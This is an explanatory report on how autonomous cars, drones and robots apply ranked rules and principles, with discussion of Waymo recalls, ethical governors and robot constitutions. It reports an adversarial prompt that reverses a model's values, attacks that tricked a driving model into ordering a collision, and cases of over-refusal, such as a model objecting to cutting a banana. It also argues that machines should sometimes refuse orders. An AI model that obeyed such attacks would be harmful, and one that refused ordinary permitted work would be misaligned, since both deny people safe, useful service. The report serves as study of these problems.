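| Brake hard and swerve | 0 | 0.8 | 3 |

Braking gently is the worst plan, because it is the only one that violates the top rule. Braking hard while swerving is worse than doing either alone, because it adds a violation and gains nothing. The rulebook doesn't rank braking hard against swerving. The designers can leave that choice to some other criterion, or a regulator can rank the centre line above comfort, so that the car brakes hard.

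Many planners instead multiply each violation by a weight and add up the results. If the weights are badly chosen, a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh a gentle collision. A rulebook prevents this, and outsiders can inspect and criticise its priorities without studying weights.

Under strict ranking, the smallest difference on a higher rule outweighs any difference on a lower one. If the top rule is to minimise the risk of a collision, and driving always carries some risk, the best plan is not to drive at all. Designers can avoid this by treating risks below some threshold as zero, but choosing the threshold raises the same kind of question as choosing weights.

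Two papers from 2026 extend this approach. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* combines it with temporal logic and ranks the rules in a single list. The planner compares plans on the top rule first and uses lower rules only to break ties. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* applies partially ordered priorities, drawn from legal guidelines, to several vehicles whose plans affect one another.

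### Translating the law with language models

Writing the formulas by hand is slow and requires someone who understands both law and logic. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues considered it impossible to turn written standards into formal specifications that checking tools could use. Language models have since automated part of this work, with moderate accuracy. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) reports that TR2MTL, a 2024 system, used GPT-4 to translate German and international traffic rules into temporal logic and got 72.91 percent right.

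In a harder test, Zin and colleagues took 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line, and kept the courts' ambiguous phrasing. They asked GPT-4.1 to translate each rule into Prolog, a programming language based on logical facts and rules. Their prompt told the model to identify who may or may not do what, describe the road scene, including facts the rule leaves unstated, and only then write the code. With this prompt, the model translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. With two simpler prompts, which gave it 19 worked examples instead, it translated 12 correctly from the original wording and 11 from a simplified, more regular English.

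The lead over the simpler prompts is only three or four rules out of 20, so it may not hold on a larger sample. All three methods failed on the same three rules. One forbids drivers to start overtaking in a lane so narrow that the car would have to cross the line, and no translation included the link between the narrow lane and the ban. Another covers what a pedestrian crossing the road may trust drivers to do, which does not fit naturally into a command to a car.

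Newer models would probably score higher than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025. An error rate of one in four means an expert has to check every translation, though checking a draft may still be quicker than writing one. A language model might interpret traffic rules loosely if they were in its prompt, so *SanDRA* leaves them out and adds the formal rules to its check on the model's proposed actions.

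Some failures came more from the target language than from the language model. Prolog has no built-in way to express time, so an instruction to stop until the light turned green tended to become a permanent ban. The translations also rarely specified which of two conflicting rules took precedence. Where the law required a safe distance, the model often wrote a condition called safe_distance without defining it in metres. Zin and colleagues point out that this condition is faithful to the law but unusable by a car.

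### Gaps in the rules

Legislators often leave such terms vague on purpose, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that no rule could be precise enough to cover everything. He called this the open texture of rules. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. He said lawmakers can't settle all such questions beforehand because they can't foresee every combination of circumstances. And because they have not considered the toy car, they have not decided whether quiet in the park matters more than the child's enjoyment, so somebody has to decide that when the case arises.

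A human park keeper can notice that it is unclear whether a toy car counts as a vehicle, and think about it. A rule checker that tests whether an object is a vehicle returns true or false, as it would for a lorry. The people who wrote the definition or labelled the perception software's training images have already determined the answer, perhaps without thinking about toy cars. Designers can add a third answer, "unclear", but they then need another rule for what the autonomous car should do when it gets that answer.

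The German white-line cases show how much interpretation a simple rule can need. One ruling forbids vehicles and their cargo from projecting over a solid centre line. Another allows properly stowed cargo to project over it if this keeps traffic on the right out of danger without endangering oncoming traffic. A third allows drivers to cross the line in exceptional cases but does not list them. Courts work out such exceptions after drivers have faced the situation. A rule-based car that meets a new situation before any court has ruled on it can only apply the existing wording or stop.

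Maritime law raises the same problem. The collision regulations assume a human at the helm, and many of their provisions are ambiguous, according to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025). Some researchers have dealt with this using fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the other ship is close" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Their software combines distance, speed and ability to manoeuvre into advice such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust". This removes the sudden jump between close and not close, but the researchers still had to decide how the degree of closeness falls with distance.

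Hart thought that rules worked well enough in plain cases, and most driving consists of plain cases. His critic Lon Fuller doubted that a case could be plain without considering the rule's purpose. In 1958 Fuller asked whether Hart's ban on vehicles in a park would apply to a working military truck that local people wanted to mount there on a pedestal as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the ban does not seem intended for it. If Fuller was right, a car can go wrong even where every word of a rule plainly applies, as when it waits indefinitely at a light stuck on red. Marking doubtful cases as "unclear" would not help there, because the wording is not in doubt.

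### A traffic officer hidden from view

Even a complete and consistent set of rules gives the wrong result if the world model is wrong. On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed a recall of its automated driving system over how its cars responded to people directing traffic by hand. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, apparently the whole driverless fleet. A second recall filed that day concerned closed freeway lanes.

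The hand-signal recall followed a collision on May 8, 2026. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the collision from the company's filing. One of the officers directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

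The car had recognised the officer and obeyed the signal, so it did not lack a rule about hand signals. It failed to keep the instruction in force once the officer was out of sight. Temporal logic makes the difference easy to see. Under

G(sees stop signal → stopped),

the duty to wait ends as soon as something blocks the view. Under

G(stop signal → (stopped U release signal)),

it lasts until the officer waves the car on. The car behaved as if it were following the first formula, although the published accounts do not establish how Waymo's software stores such commands. The second formula also places more demands on the world model, which has to remember the command and recognise the signal that ends it. If the officer walks away without giving that signal, a car that follows the formula literally will never move.

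The vehicle it hit was also missing from the car's model of the intersection. A driver who cannot see past an obstruction has to allow for something being behind it, and RSS has a rule requiring this. A car can apply that rule only if its world model records the areas its sensors cannot see as well as the objects they have found.

Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on November 6, according to AutoSpies and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The formal recall therefore came after the repair, as often happens when a company owns all the affected cars and can update them remotely.

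### The school bus recall

Rules can conflict even when each is sensible and the world model is accurate. The collision regulations at sea, for example, define encounters between two vessels, so a ship that meets two others at once may be required to hold its course for one and turn for the other. Waymo's cars encountered this kind of conflict on the road in 2025, after a change to part of the software that contained no traffic rules.

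Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, and to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. These aims rarely conflict, because a bus that is letting children off is already stopped, so other cars aren't holding it up. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, explains how they came to conflict.

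A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how Waymo's cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its arm out. The feature for priority vehicles existed before the release but had not caused this behaviour.

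In terms of the pipeline, the designers had left two rules without a suitable ranking, and the omission went unnoticed because the old prediction software almost never triggered both at once. Testing the rules alone would not have revealed the problem, because they had not changed, and neither would checking only whether the new predictions were more accurate on average. Engineers would have had to run the whole system in scenes with stopped school buses. The recall report describes the cars' behaviour but not their code, so the conflict may have been between numerical penalties or learned preferences rather than two written rules, but these would also have needed a clear priority.

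The first known case came on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found it through its own monitoring. That month an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. NHTSA said the car in the incident that prompted the investigation had passed near students getting off the bus.

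During October, Waymo's engineers noticed that its cars were passing school buses more often, traced the cause and wrote a correction. On October 30, a company safety committee decided to release the correction outside the normal schedule, and it reached all the affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. This kind of repair is easy to state in a rulebook because it adds one ranking between two existing rules.

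The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes. In one, a car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The Washington Times reported that five of the 19 happened after Waymo had told the district that the software was up to date. Some of those cars may not yet have received the update, which took nearly two weeks to reach the whole fleet.

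Waymo's safety board decided to issue a recall on December 2, after comparing the problem with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company filed the recall on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions linked to the behaviour. It argued that the cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus. This ability lowers the risk, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child may run out too late for anyone to stop.

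The incidents continued into 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructs one of them. On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. The car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the stopped bus.

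These preliminary findings point to a different cause from the one in the recall. The car stopped but could not reliably identify what its sensors detected. A person then gave it a false answer, and its rules permitted it to go based on that answer. It had not put another vehicle's progress ahead of the bus.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the 2025 remedy had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and offences are cited only if somebody records them.

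The regulator will try to establish what caused the later incidents. If the cars were still giving way to the wrong vehicle, the remedy was incomplete. If most of the incidents resembled the one on January 12, the new priority may have worked as Waymo intended, because no ranking of rules can correct a false report that the bus's signals are off. In June 2026 Waymo also recalled cars that could enter freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons: the cars put too much priority on avoiding other hazards, or they failed to recognise the zone.

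## Deciding by ranked principles when rules fail

Waymo could write a priority for stopped school buses because its cars meet them every school day. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis of law, the legal scholar Kaplow (1992) argued that a rule is worth writing when the same case recurs often. Lawmakers give a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, its content before anyone acts. Courts give a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", its content afterwards, when they apply it to what somebody did. Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply. A rule that takes 300 hours to research and saves three hours per case breaks even at the hundredth case. For situations that are rare and never quite alike, a standard takes less work overall.

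The comparison with machines is imperfect because a court has months to decide what was reasonable, while a machine has to decide before it acts, perhaps in seconds. For a machine, the main drawback of a standard is the risk of a bad decision.

In rare cases, a drone may have to cross a geofence to avoid crashing among people, and an exception written for that situation would probably not fit the next emergency. Fisher and colleagues suggest that designers and regulators decide which outcomes are worse than others. A drone that must hit either a pile of rubbish or a parked car should hit the rubbish, and any injury to a person should count as worse than any damage to property.

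Some machines can do without such principles. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch itself off in almost any odd situation. Fisher and colleagues doubt that automated trading systems would use principles, because these systems trade too fast.

### Agents with beliefs, goals and plans

Many explicit versions of this idea use a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent, a program that bases its decisions on three kinds of data. Its beliefs are its information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The names come from human psychology, but they refer to entries in the program's memory.

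A programmer also gives the agent a library of plans. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. For an unmanned aircraft, the trigger might be a new belief that another aircraft is approaching head-on, and the condition might be that the unmanned aircraft is cruising. The steps are to request a route to the right, follow it, and wait to see whether the danger has passed. Up to this point the agent is rule-based, since the plan applies the rules of the air.

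*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way for an autonomous agent to choose a plan when its rules fail. An earlier paper by the same team, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes the steps in a prototype called Ethan. The agent rules out each plan it has already tried for its current goal. If no plan is left, it sends the goal and a list of relevant principles to a separate planner. The planner returns new plans, each labelled with the principles it might violate. The agent then carries out the plan it ranks first, and if that fails, it tries the next.

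In one test scenario, an intruder flew straight at an aircraft controlled by an agent called Ethan. Ethan turned right, as the rules require, but the intruder kept coming. An agent following only the rules would have turned right again, but Ethan broke the rule and turned left. When the intruder matched that turn too, Ethan flew back to base.

### Ranking the violations

The principles are ranked by how serious it is to violate them. The agent compares plans by the most serious violation each one risks and uses lesser violations only to break ties, like the planners that rank traffic rules in a single list.

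Dennis and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three places to land. The numbers give the rank of each principle, with 5 the gravest:

| Landing site | Principles the landing might violate |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Spare critical infrastructure (4), avoid objects on the ground (3), obey the low-flying rule (2), protect own aircraft (1) |
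| Field with people | Avoid people (5), obey the low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Spare critical infrastructure (4), obey the low-flying rule (2) |

The field with people is the worst option, because only landing there risks a violation of rank 5. The other two sites tie, since the gravest violation risked at each has rank 4. The next gravest has rank 3 at the field with power lines and rank 2 on the road, so the aircraft lands on the road.

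The road also has the lowest total when the ranks are added up, at 6. If a lorry turns onto the road and rules it out, the remaining totals are 10 for the power lines and 7 for the people. An agent that chose the lowest total would then land among the people, while one that followed the ranking would go to the power lines.

Ethan records only whether a plan might violate each rule, while nuTonomy's rulebooks score how badly the plan violates it. In Ethan, a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone therefore counts the same as a near certainty, unless the planner applies a threshold.

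Another way to take degree into account is to learn the trade-offs from experts. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson developed. Professional ethicists judge what a machine should do in sample cases, and a learning program turns their judgements into a general principle for comparing two actions. The principle uses the difference between the actions on each ethical feature, such as privacy or patient safety, so a large difference can lead to a different answer from a small one. Researchers have used GenEth to control a simulated care robot, which had to choose among six actions, including recharging itself and reminding a patient to take medication.

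### Vetoes and simulated outcomes

A machine can also use principles to block actions that another program proposes. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, describes such a component for autonomous weapons. It works much like a safety filter, but it checks actions against the laws of war and rules of engagement instead of limits on distance and speed.

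When the weapon's planner proposes a lethal action, the governor gathers the available information, puts it into logical form, and checks the action against a list of prohibitions and obligations. If the action violates a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet, the governor vetoes it, has the planner produce another plan, and alerts the operator. Otherwise, it searches for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to bystanders.

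A veto is useful only when doing nothing is acceptable. It can stop a weapon from firing, but an aircraft without fuel has to land somewhere. Dennis and colleagues therefore let their agent violate a principle when every alternative is worse.

The governor also needs accurate information. Its designers assumed the weapon could tell targets from bystanders in the confusion of battle, and in their case studies they supplied this information in advance.

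Before a robot moves, the consequence engine developed at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory simulates each action open to it, along with the likely movements of people and other robots nearby. The engine scores each outcome by how close any human would come to danger, how close the robot itself would come, and how near the robot would be to its goal. It then adds the weighted scores and selects the action with the best total. *Towards an ethical robot*, by Winfield, Blum and Liu, reports experiments with small wheeled robots in which the robot sometimes put itself at risk to keep a second robot from harm.

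Winfield (2014) describes a run in which the rescuer had two robots to save, switched back and forth between them, and reached neither. A robot that rescores its options from scratch in every cycle is prone to this because a small movement can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal options. An intention, in the belief-desire-intention (BDI) sense, would bias the robot toward finishing the rescue it had started.

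Simulation works well for predicting collisions, but Dennis and Fisher doubt it could show whether an action threatens somebody's autonomy, or their privacy within a family. They also found that most of these systems only accept, reject or rank options from an underlying program. Such systems can't select the best action if that program never proposes it.

### An experiment with conflicting obligations

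In *Moral Rebel Agents* (September 2026), Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo measured how different combinations of principles affect the same agent. They simulated a rescue vehicle on a 20-by-20 grid with five victims and five square hazard zones. The user assigned the vehicle one victim to rescue, but it could notice others within five cells of it. Each victim had to be picked up within 45 units of time, and the vehicle could carry two at once.

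The researchers compared five designs. The "amoral" agent went directly to the assigned victim, through hazards if necessary. The utilitarian agent also picked up other victims if doing so raised a utility score. The deontic agent (from the Greek for duty) did only the assigned task but followed a norm against entering hazards. A fourth agent combined the utility score with the norm. The fifth, called dutiful, added a commitment to the assigned victim, so it made a detour only if it could still reach that victim in time.

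Each design ran through the same 1,000 random scenarios under two conditions. Entering a hazard cell violated the norm in both, but it added five units of time in the first and none in the second.

Without the time penalty, the dutiful agent completed 81.1 percent of its assigned rescues, and the agent that combined utility and norms completed 50.7 percent. Neither ever entered a hazard. The dutiful agent also saved more people overall, an average of 1.54 per scenario compared with 1.36.

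The utility calculation helps explain the gap. Picking up a victim adds 50 points, each unit of time subtracts one, and each death subtracts 100. When the agent considers a detour, it compares its present score with its score just after the pickup, so a victim five cells away is worth about 45 points. If the detour makes the vehicle too late for the assigned victim, that death usually comes after the pickup, and the comparison omits it. The agent broke its commitments partly because it looked only a few moves ahead. Looking further ahead might have saved more people, but the score would still have given no extra weight to the assigned victim.

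The norm also led to fewer rescues. With no time penalty, the amoral agent completed every assigned rescue, while the deontic and dutiful agents each completed 81.1 percent. The five hazard zones covered up to a fifth of the grid, so many of the victims left behind were probably inside one. The dutiful agent would leave such a person behind even when driving in would not have delayed it. Whether that is right depends on the type of hazard, which the norm does not take into account.

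The penalty changed the agents' ranking. The amoral agent fell to 72.6 percent because hazards slowed it down, while the deontic agent did better, at 81.3 percent, because it went around them.

The researchers specified the victims, the hazards and the norm in advance, and the agents' procedures refer to them by name. The experiment therefore tests how agents trade known obligations against one another, but not what they would do about a danger nobody told them to avoid.

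### General reactions to the unexpected

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020) address that problem with reactions general enough to apply to situations the designers never considered. Their examples are getting away from danger, finding shelter when under attack, and slowing down when the machine cannot understand what is happening. Engineers would separately define which sensor readings count as "danger" or "not understood", and what each reaction means for a given machine. For a car on a motorway, "slow down" would mean reducing speed, but a delivery robot in a factory could stop at once.

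They also want machines to have responsibilities as well as goals. A taxi's goal is to take its passenger to an address. If a closed road makes that impossible, a taxi with only that goal can give up, but one that is also responsible for the passenger's safety would drive to a railway station or call another taxi.

A machine can also investigate. If a large unknown object blocks a factory robot's route, the robot might look up its picture or nudge it gently to find out whether it is an empty cardboard box. This may take an arm or extra sensors that the robot doesn't need for its ordinary work. Copying others can also help. A car in an empty lane beside a long queue should probably join the queue, since the other drivers may know that the empty lane is blocked.

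These reactions can conflict. Marron and colleagues open with a picture of motorists in Japan in 2011 turning round to flee a tsunami. A car that did not recognise the wave and slowed down, which is the third reaction, would be in great danger. The reactions therefore need a ranking too, and the car must first recognise the danger. Marron and colleagues compiled the list from discussions with professionals and a workshop for students. They offer it as a starting point and report no tests of it.

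### Refusing an instruction

Sometimes a principle conflicts with a person's order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind man who tells his robot guide dog to cross on a green light when a driver on the other road is about to run the red. The paper uses this example to argue that a machine should sometimes refuse an order, provided it gives its reasons.

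Under one proposal, the machine checks first whether an instruction is feasible, then whether it is safe, then whether it breaks a law or other norm, and finally whether it is an efficient use of the machine's time. Running every check on every instruction would slow the machine down, so the checks need a trigger, such as a low battery or an order that interrupts another task.

Who may override a robot's refusal depends on the reason for it. Nobody can override a refusal based on feasibility, because a robot with an empty battery cannot fetch a sandwich. A user may accept a risk to himself but not impose one on bystanders, who have not agreed to it. If the refusal is only about efficiency or danger to the robot, the user may override it in an emergency.

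More controversially, Slavkovik and colleagues would let users override a machine that refuses an instruction on legal or ethical grounds. A passenger who needs to reach a hospital could force a robotaxi to make an illegal U-turn, but would have to understand that the turn breaks the law and accept liability for it. This approach treats the machine as a tool that extends its user's will, but it is hard to apply when the user cannot give informed consent, as may be true of someone on the way to hospital.

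The guide dog is a difficult case for this scheme. Slavkovik and colleagues first say the owner should not be able to override the dog's refusal, because obeying him could cause serious harm, but their later table lets users override refusals that protect only themselves. The owner cannot see the car, so he can meaningfully accept the risk only if the dog tells him about it, and by then there may be no time to discuss it.

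### Gaps in a ranking

An obvious objection is that a ranking of principles is a more abstract set of rules, with gaps of its own. Somebody wrote the principles in advance, put them in order and decided what counts as violating them. Ethan's designers defined every context their aircraft could be in, one for each phase of flight, and wrote the planner's output by hand for each scenario. They had therefore foreseen the circumstances that the agent's plan library didn't cover.

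A ranking can also go wrong in ways its designers miss. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a simulated smart home that was supposed to evacuate its residents if there was a fire at night. It used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers had given the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and the residents' safety a value of +10. The residents needed the lights on to see their way out, so the bad consequence was a means to the good one, and the system ruled out the evacuation.

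Each part of that model looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people asked to approve it would have missed the problem. The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix it.

Errors can be simpler than that. In another of Ethan's scenarios, an aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, with a manned aircraft crossing ahead. The agent turns left into the runway lights, which is plainly the best choice. But the paper's printed code lists the ranks in the opposite order from its text, presumably by mistake, and an agent using the printed ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) recounts the team's proof that the agent always chooses the "least unethical" plan it has. That proof would not reveal the error, because it shows only that the agent follows whatever ranking it has.

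The objection is right that designers fix the ranking beforehand, but a ranking can cover situations they have not listed. Kaplow distinguishes between how detailed a law is and when it gets its content. A ranking may be as short and rigid as any rule without anyone deciding in advance which plan it will favour. With four principles, a plan can violate any of 16 combinations, including none. One ranking puts all 16 in order, so it settles the choice whichever of them are available. There are 65,535 possible selections of these combinations, and writing a rule for each would be impractical. The low-fuel aircraft, for example, did not need a rule for that particular arrangement of roads, power lines and people.

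This advantage is limited to conflicts among values the designers included, because the agent gives no weight to a principle they left out. A ranking can resolve a clash between rules or fill a gap between them, but it cannot add an object missing from the world model or correct a wrong estimate of how well the brakes work.

Deciding by ranked principles also depends on someone connecting the principles to the situation. What "Do not harm people" rules out, for example, varies with context. Dennis and colleagues point out that moving ten metres to the left may endanger somebody when an aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air. If two contexts overlap and each has its own ranking, the rankings may not determine which of two violations is worse. For unfamiliar contexts, the team suggested that the aircraft could query another program that has information about the place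 to find out what would count as harm there, but they left this to future work. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites a later system by Ghosh and Smith that allows for changes in the surroundings, again with an unmanned aircraft as the test case. Other researchers give written principles to neural networks and rely on what the networks have learned about the world to connect those principles to the situation.

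## Learned models that reason from principles

Ethan's designers had to specify by hand what "do not harm people" rules out in each phase of flight. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, can often infer what the principle rules out in a given situation, because its training data contain a great deal about dangers such as hot stoves and chainsaws, and about vulnerable people such as small children.

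### From an image to an action

The model receives an image and a written instruction and converts both into tokens, each standing for a piece of a word or a patch of the image. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The output may be a judgement, a plan or, in a vision-language-action model, a movement of the machine.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro a picture of a kitchen, a list of rules, and an instruction for a robot chef to leave the room with the stove on. The model replied that the instruction broke the rule about fire hazards and proposed turning off the stove first.

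The model cited a general rule about hazards and inferred that it applied to a lit stove. A conventional rule checker would have needed code identifying a lit stove as a hazard. The disadvantage is that nobody can list in advance everything the model will classify as a hazard.

### Principles in the prompt or in the training

In the kitchen example, the principles were in the prompt, the text that accompanies each request, where anyone can read them and change them in minutes. A factory could tell its robots to freeze whenever a person comes near, while a hospital, whose robots have to work among people, could leave that rule out. But the model has to process the text for every decision, and it may misapply the principles.

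Developers can instead train the model on examples until its answers fit the principles. The model then needs no extra text, but the principles exist only in the network's weights, where nobody can read them, so an outsider can only test how the model behaves. Changing a principle requires training the model again. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind trained its robot-reasoning models on questions about physical safety. These models scored about the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, on questions about pictured scenes and injury reports, which suggests that general training supplies most of the knowledge those questions require.

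Some methods combine written principles with training. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and the developer then trains it on the results. Sermanet and colleagues see good reasons to put the principles in the prompt even for a well-trained model, because different models learn different things in training, and the small, fast ones that suit robots may not know enough about safety.

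### Writing a constitution for robots

A robot constitution is a list of rules for behaviour, written in ordinary language and included in a model's prompt. Google DeepMind used one in 2024 in AutoRT, a system in which a language model proposed tasks for a fleet of robots and then criticised its own proposals. The constitution covered safety and the limits of the robot's body. People wrote it by hand, which Sermanet and colleagues at the same company thought limited how well it could handle rare hazards.

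They instead generated rules from imagined accidents. They started with a video frame of a robot or a person doing an everyday task. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child beside the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator edited the frame to match. The vision-language model then wrote several contexts for the new picture, good and bad instructions for each context, and rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule forbids pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. The contexts matter because picking up the chainsaw to cut a table leg makes sense for a demolition robot but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

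To turn thousands of such rules into a constitution, a model went through the list and added a rule only if it covered something new and created no ethical conflict. In another procedure, a model imagined a case in which following a rule would go wrong, amended the rule to allow for it, and then looked for another such case. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human, which would stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut. The amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

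The team tested the constitutions on a new benchmark, ASIMOV, by comparing a model's answers with people's judgements of whether an instruction was undesirable. Random guessing would get about half of them right. Gemini 1.5 Pro took the test in a normal mode and in an "adversary" mode, in which the prompt told it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution strictly. These are six of the results:

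| Constitution | Length (characters) | Agreement with people, normal mode (%) | Agreement with people, adversary mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 |
| Short text about a "good person", amended once | 929 | 88.8 | 61.3 |
| 32 rules generated from images | 2,990 | 79.1 | 58.4 |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 |

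The paper's headline figure, 84.3 percent, is the average of the two scores for the longest constitution. In normal mode, the model scored only 4 points higher with that constitution than with none, and a text of 929 characters did slightly better than the longest constitution. The benefit may be even smaller than 4 points, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The model agreed with people less often with the 32 unamended rules than with no rules, and ten rounds of amendment made the Three Laws worse in both modes.

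The long constitution had a much larger advantage when the prompt reversed the model's values. A model can follow a rule against leaving a fenced area without knowing what is good, but advice to act like a good person is only as reliable as the model's notion of goodness. Detailed rules therefore protect mainly against a badly behaved model, but a prompt of 298,000 characters slows every decision. A constitution of 32 rules and 12,545 characters, drawn from science fiction, averaged 82.3 percent over the two modes, so a much shorter text provides most of the benefit.

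The team also tested whether a second model could catch dangerous orders in seven cases where an attacker had tricked a driving model into, for example, ordering the car to hit a pedestrian. The second model caught all seven when given some constitutions. It also caught all seven without a constitution, as long as its prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and stressed that the situation was real.

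Longer lists of rules still need interpretation. In a live demonstration, a model with a constitution correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, but it also objected to cutting a banana because it classed the banana as a fragile item. This is another case of Hart's problem of open texture, and the model handled it worse than a person would.

### Misreading the scene

Good principles do little to help a robot that misjudges its surroundings. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on ASIMOV-2.0, a new version of the benchmark.

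GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each identified the most likely injury more than 90 percent of the time in written scenarios based on hospital injury reports. They were worse at judging how a proposed action would change the risk, where the top models scored 74 percent. Opus 4.1 was 27 percent less accurate on short computer-generated videos of accidents than on text, and GPT-5 was 40 percent less accurate. Gemini's drop was smaller, but its estimate of the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury was within half a second of the correct time in only 56 percent of videos.

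The models had particular trouble with the limits of a robot's body. A model might be told that a robot can lift 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two, and asked to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. In 164 such tests, the models pointed to a forbidden object 38.6 to 75 percent of the time. About a quarter of Opus 4.1's violations, the largest group, concerned what a gripper of a given type and shape can hold.

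A small amount of training helped considerably. The researchers used 200 further examples to train a Gemini robotics model to list every object in the picture, mark whether each satisfied the constraint, and point only to those that did. They then penalised it for pointing to forbidden objects. The resulting model had the lowest violation rate of all, and its reasoning was half as long as before. But the same process generated the training and test pictures, so the improvement might be smaller in a real kitchen.

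More reasoning usually reduced violations, especially in small models, but the GPT models did not improve steadily with longer reasoning. Jindal and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues, which found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident in wrong answers. A long explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model has interpreted the scene correctly.

In July 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a further version of the ASIMOV benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, with a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics ER 2. This model plans a robot's task and directs a separate model that controls the motors. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain.

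Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model did better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and resumed work once the area was clear. Its perception of ordinary tasks was uneven. In 57.4 percent of cases, it correctly identified which fifth of a task a video frame came from.

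*Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's official description of the model, tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work such as healthcare or transport. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, adds that a good result on ASIMOV-Agentic would not establish what a particular robot is authorised to do at a particular site.

### Fast driving and slow reasoning

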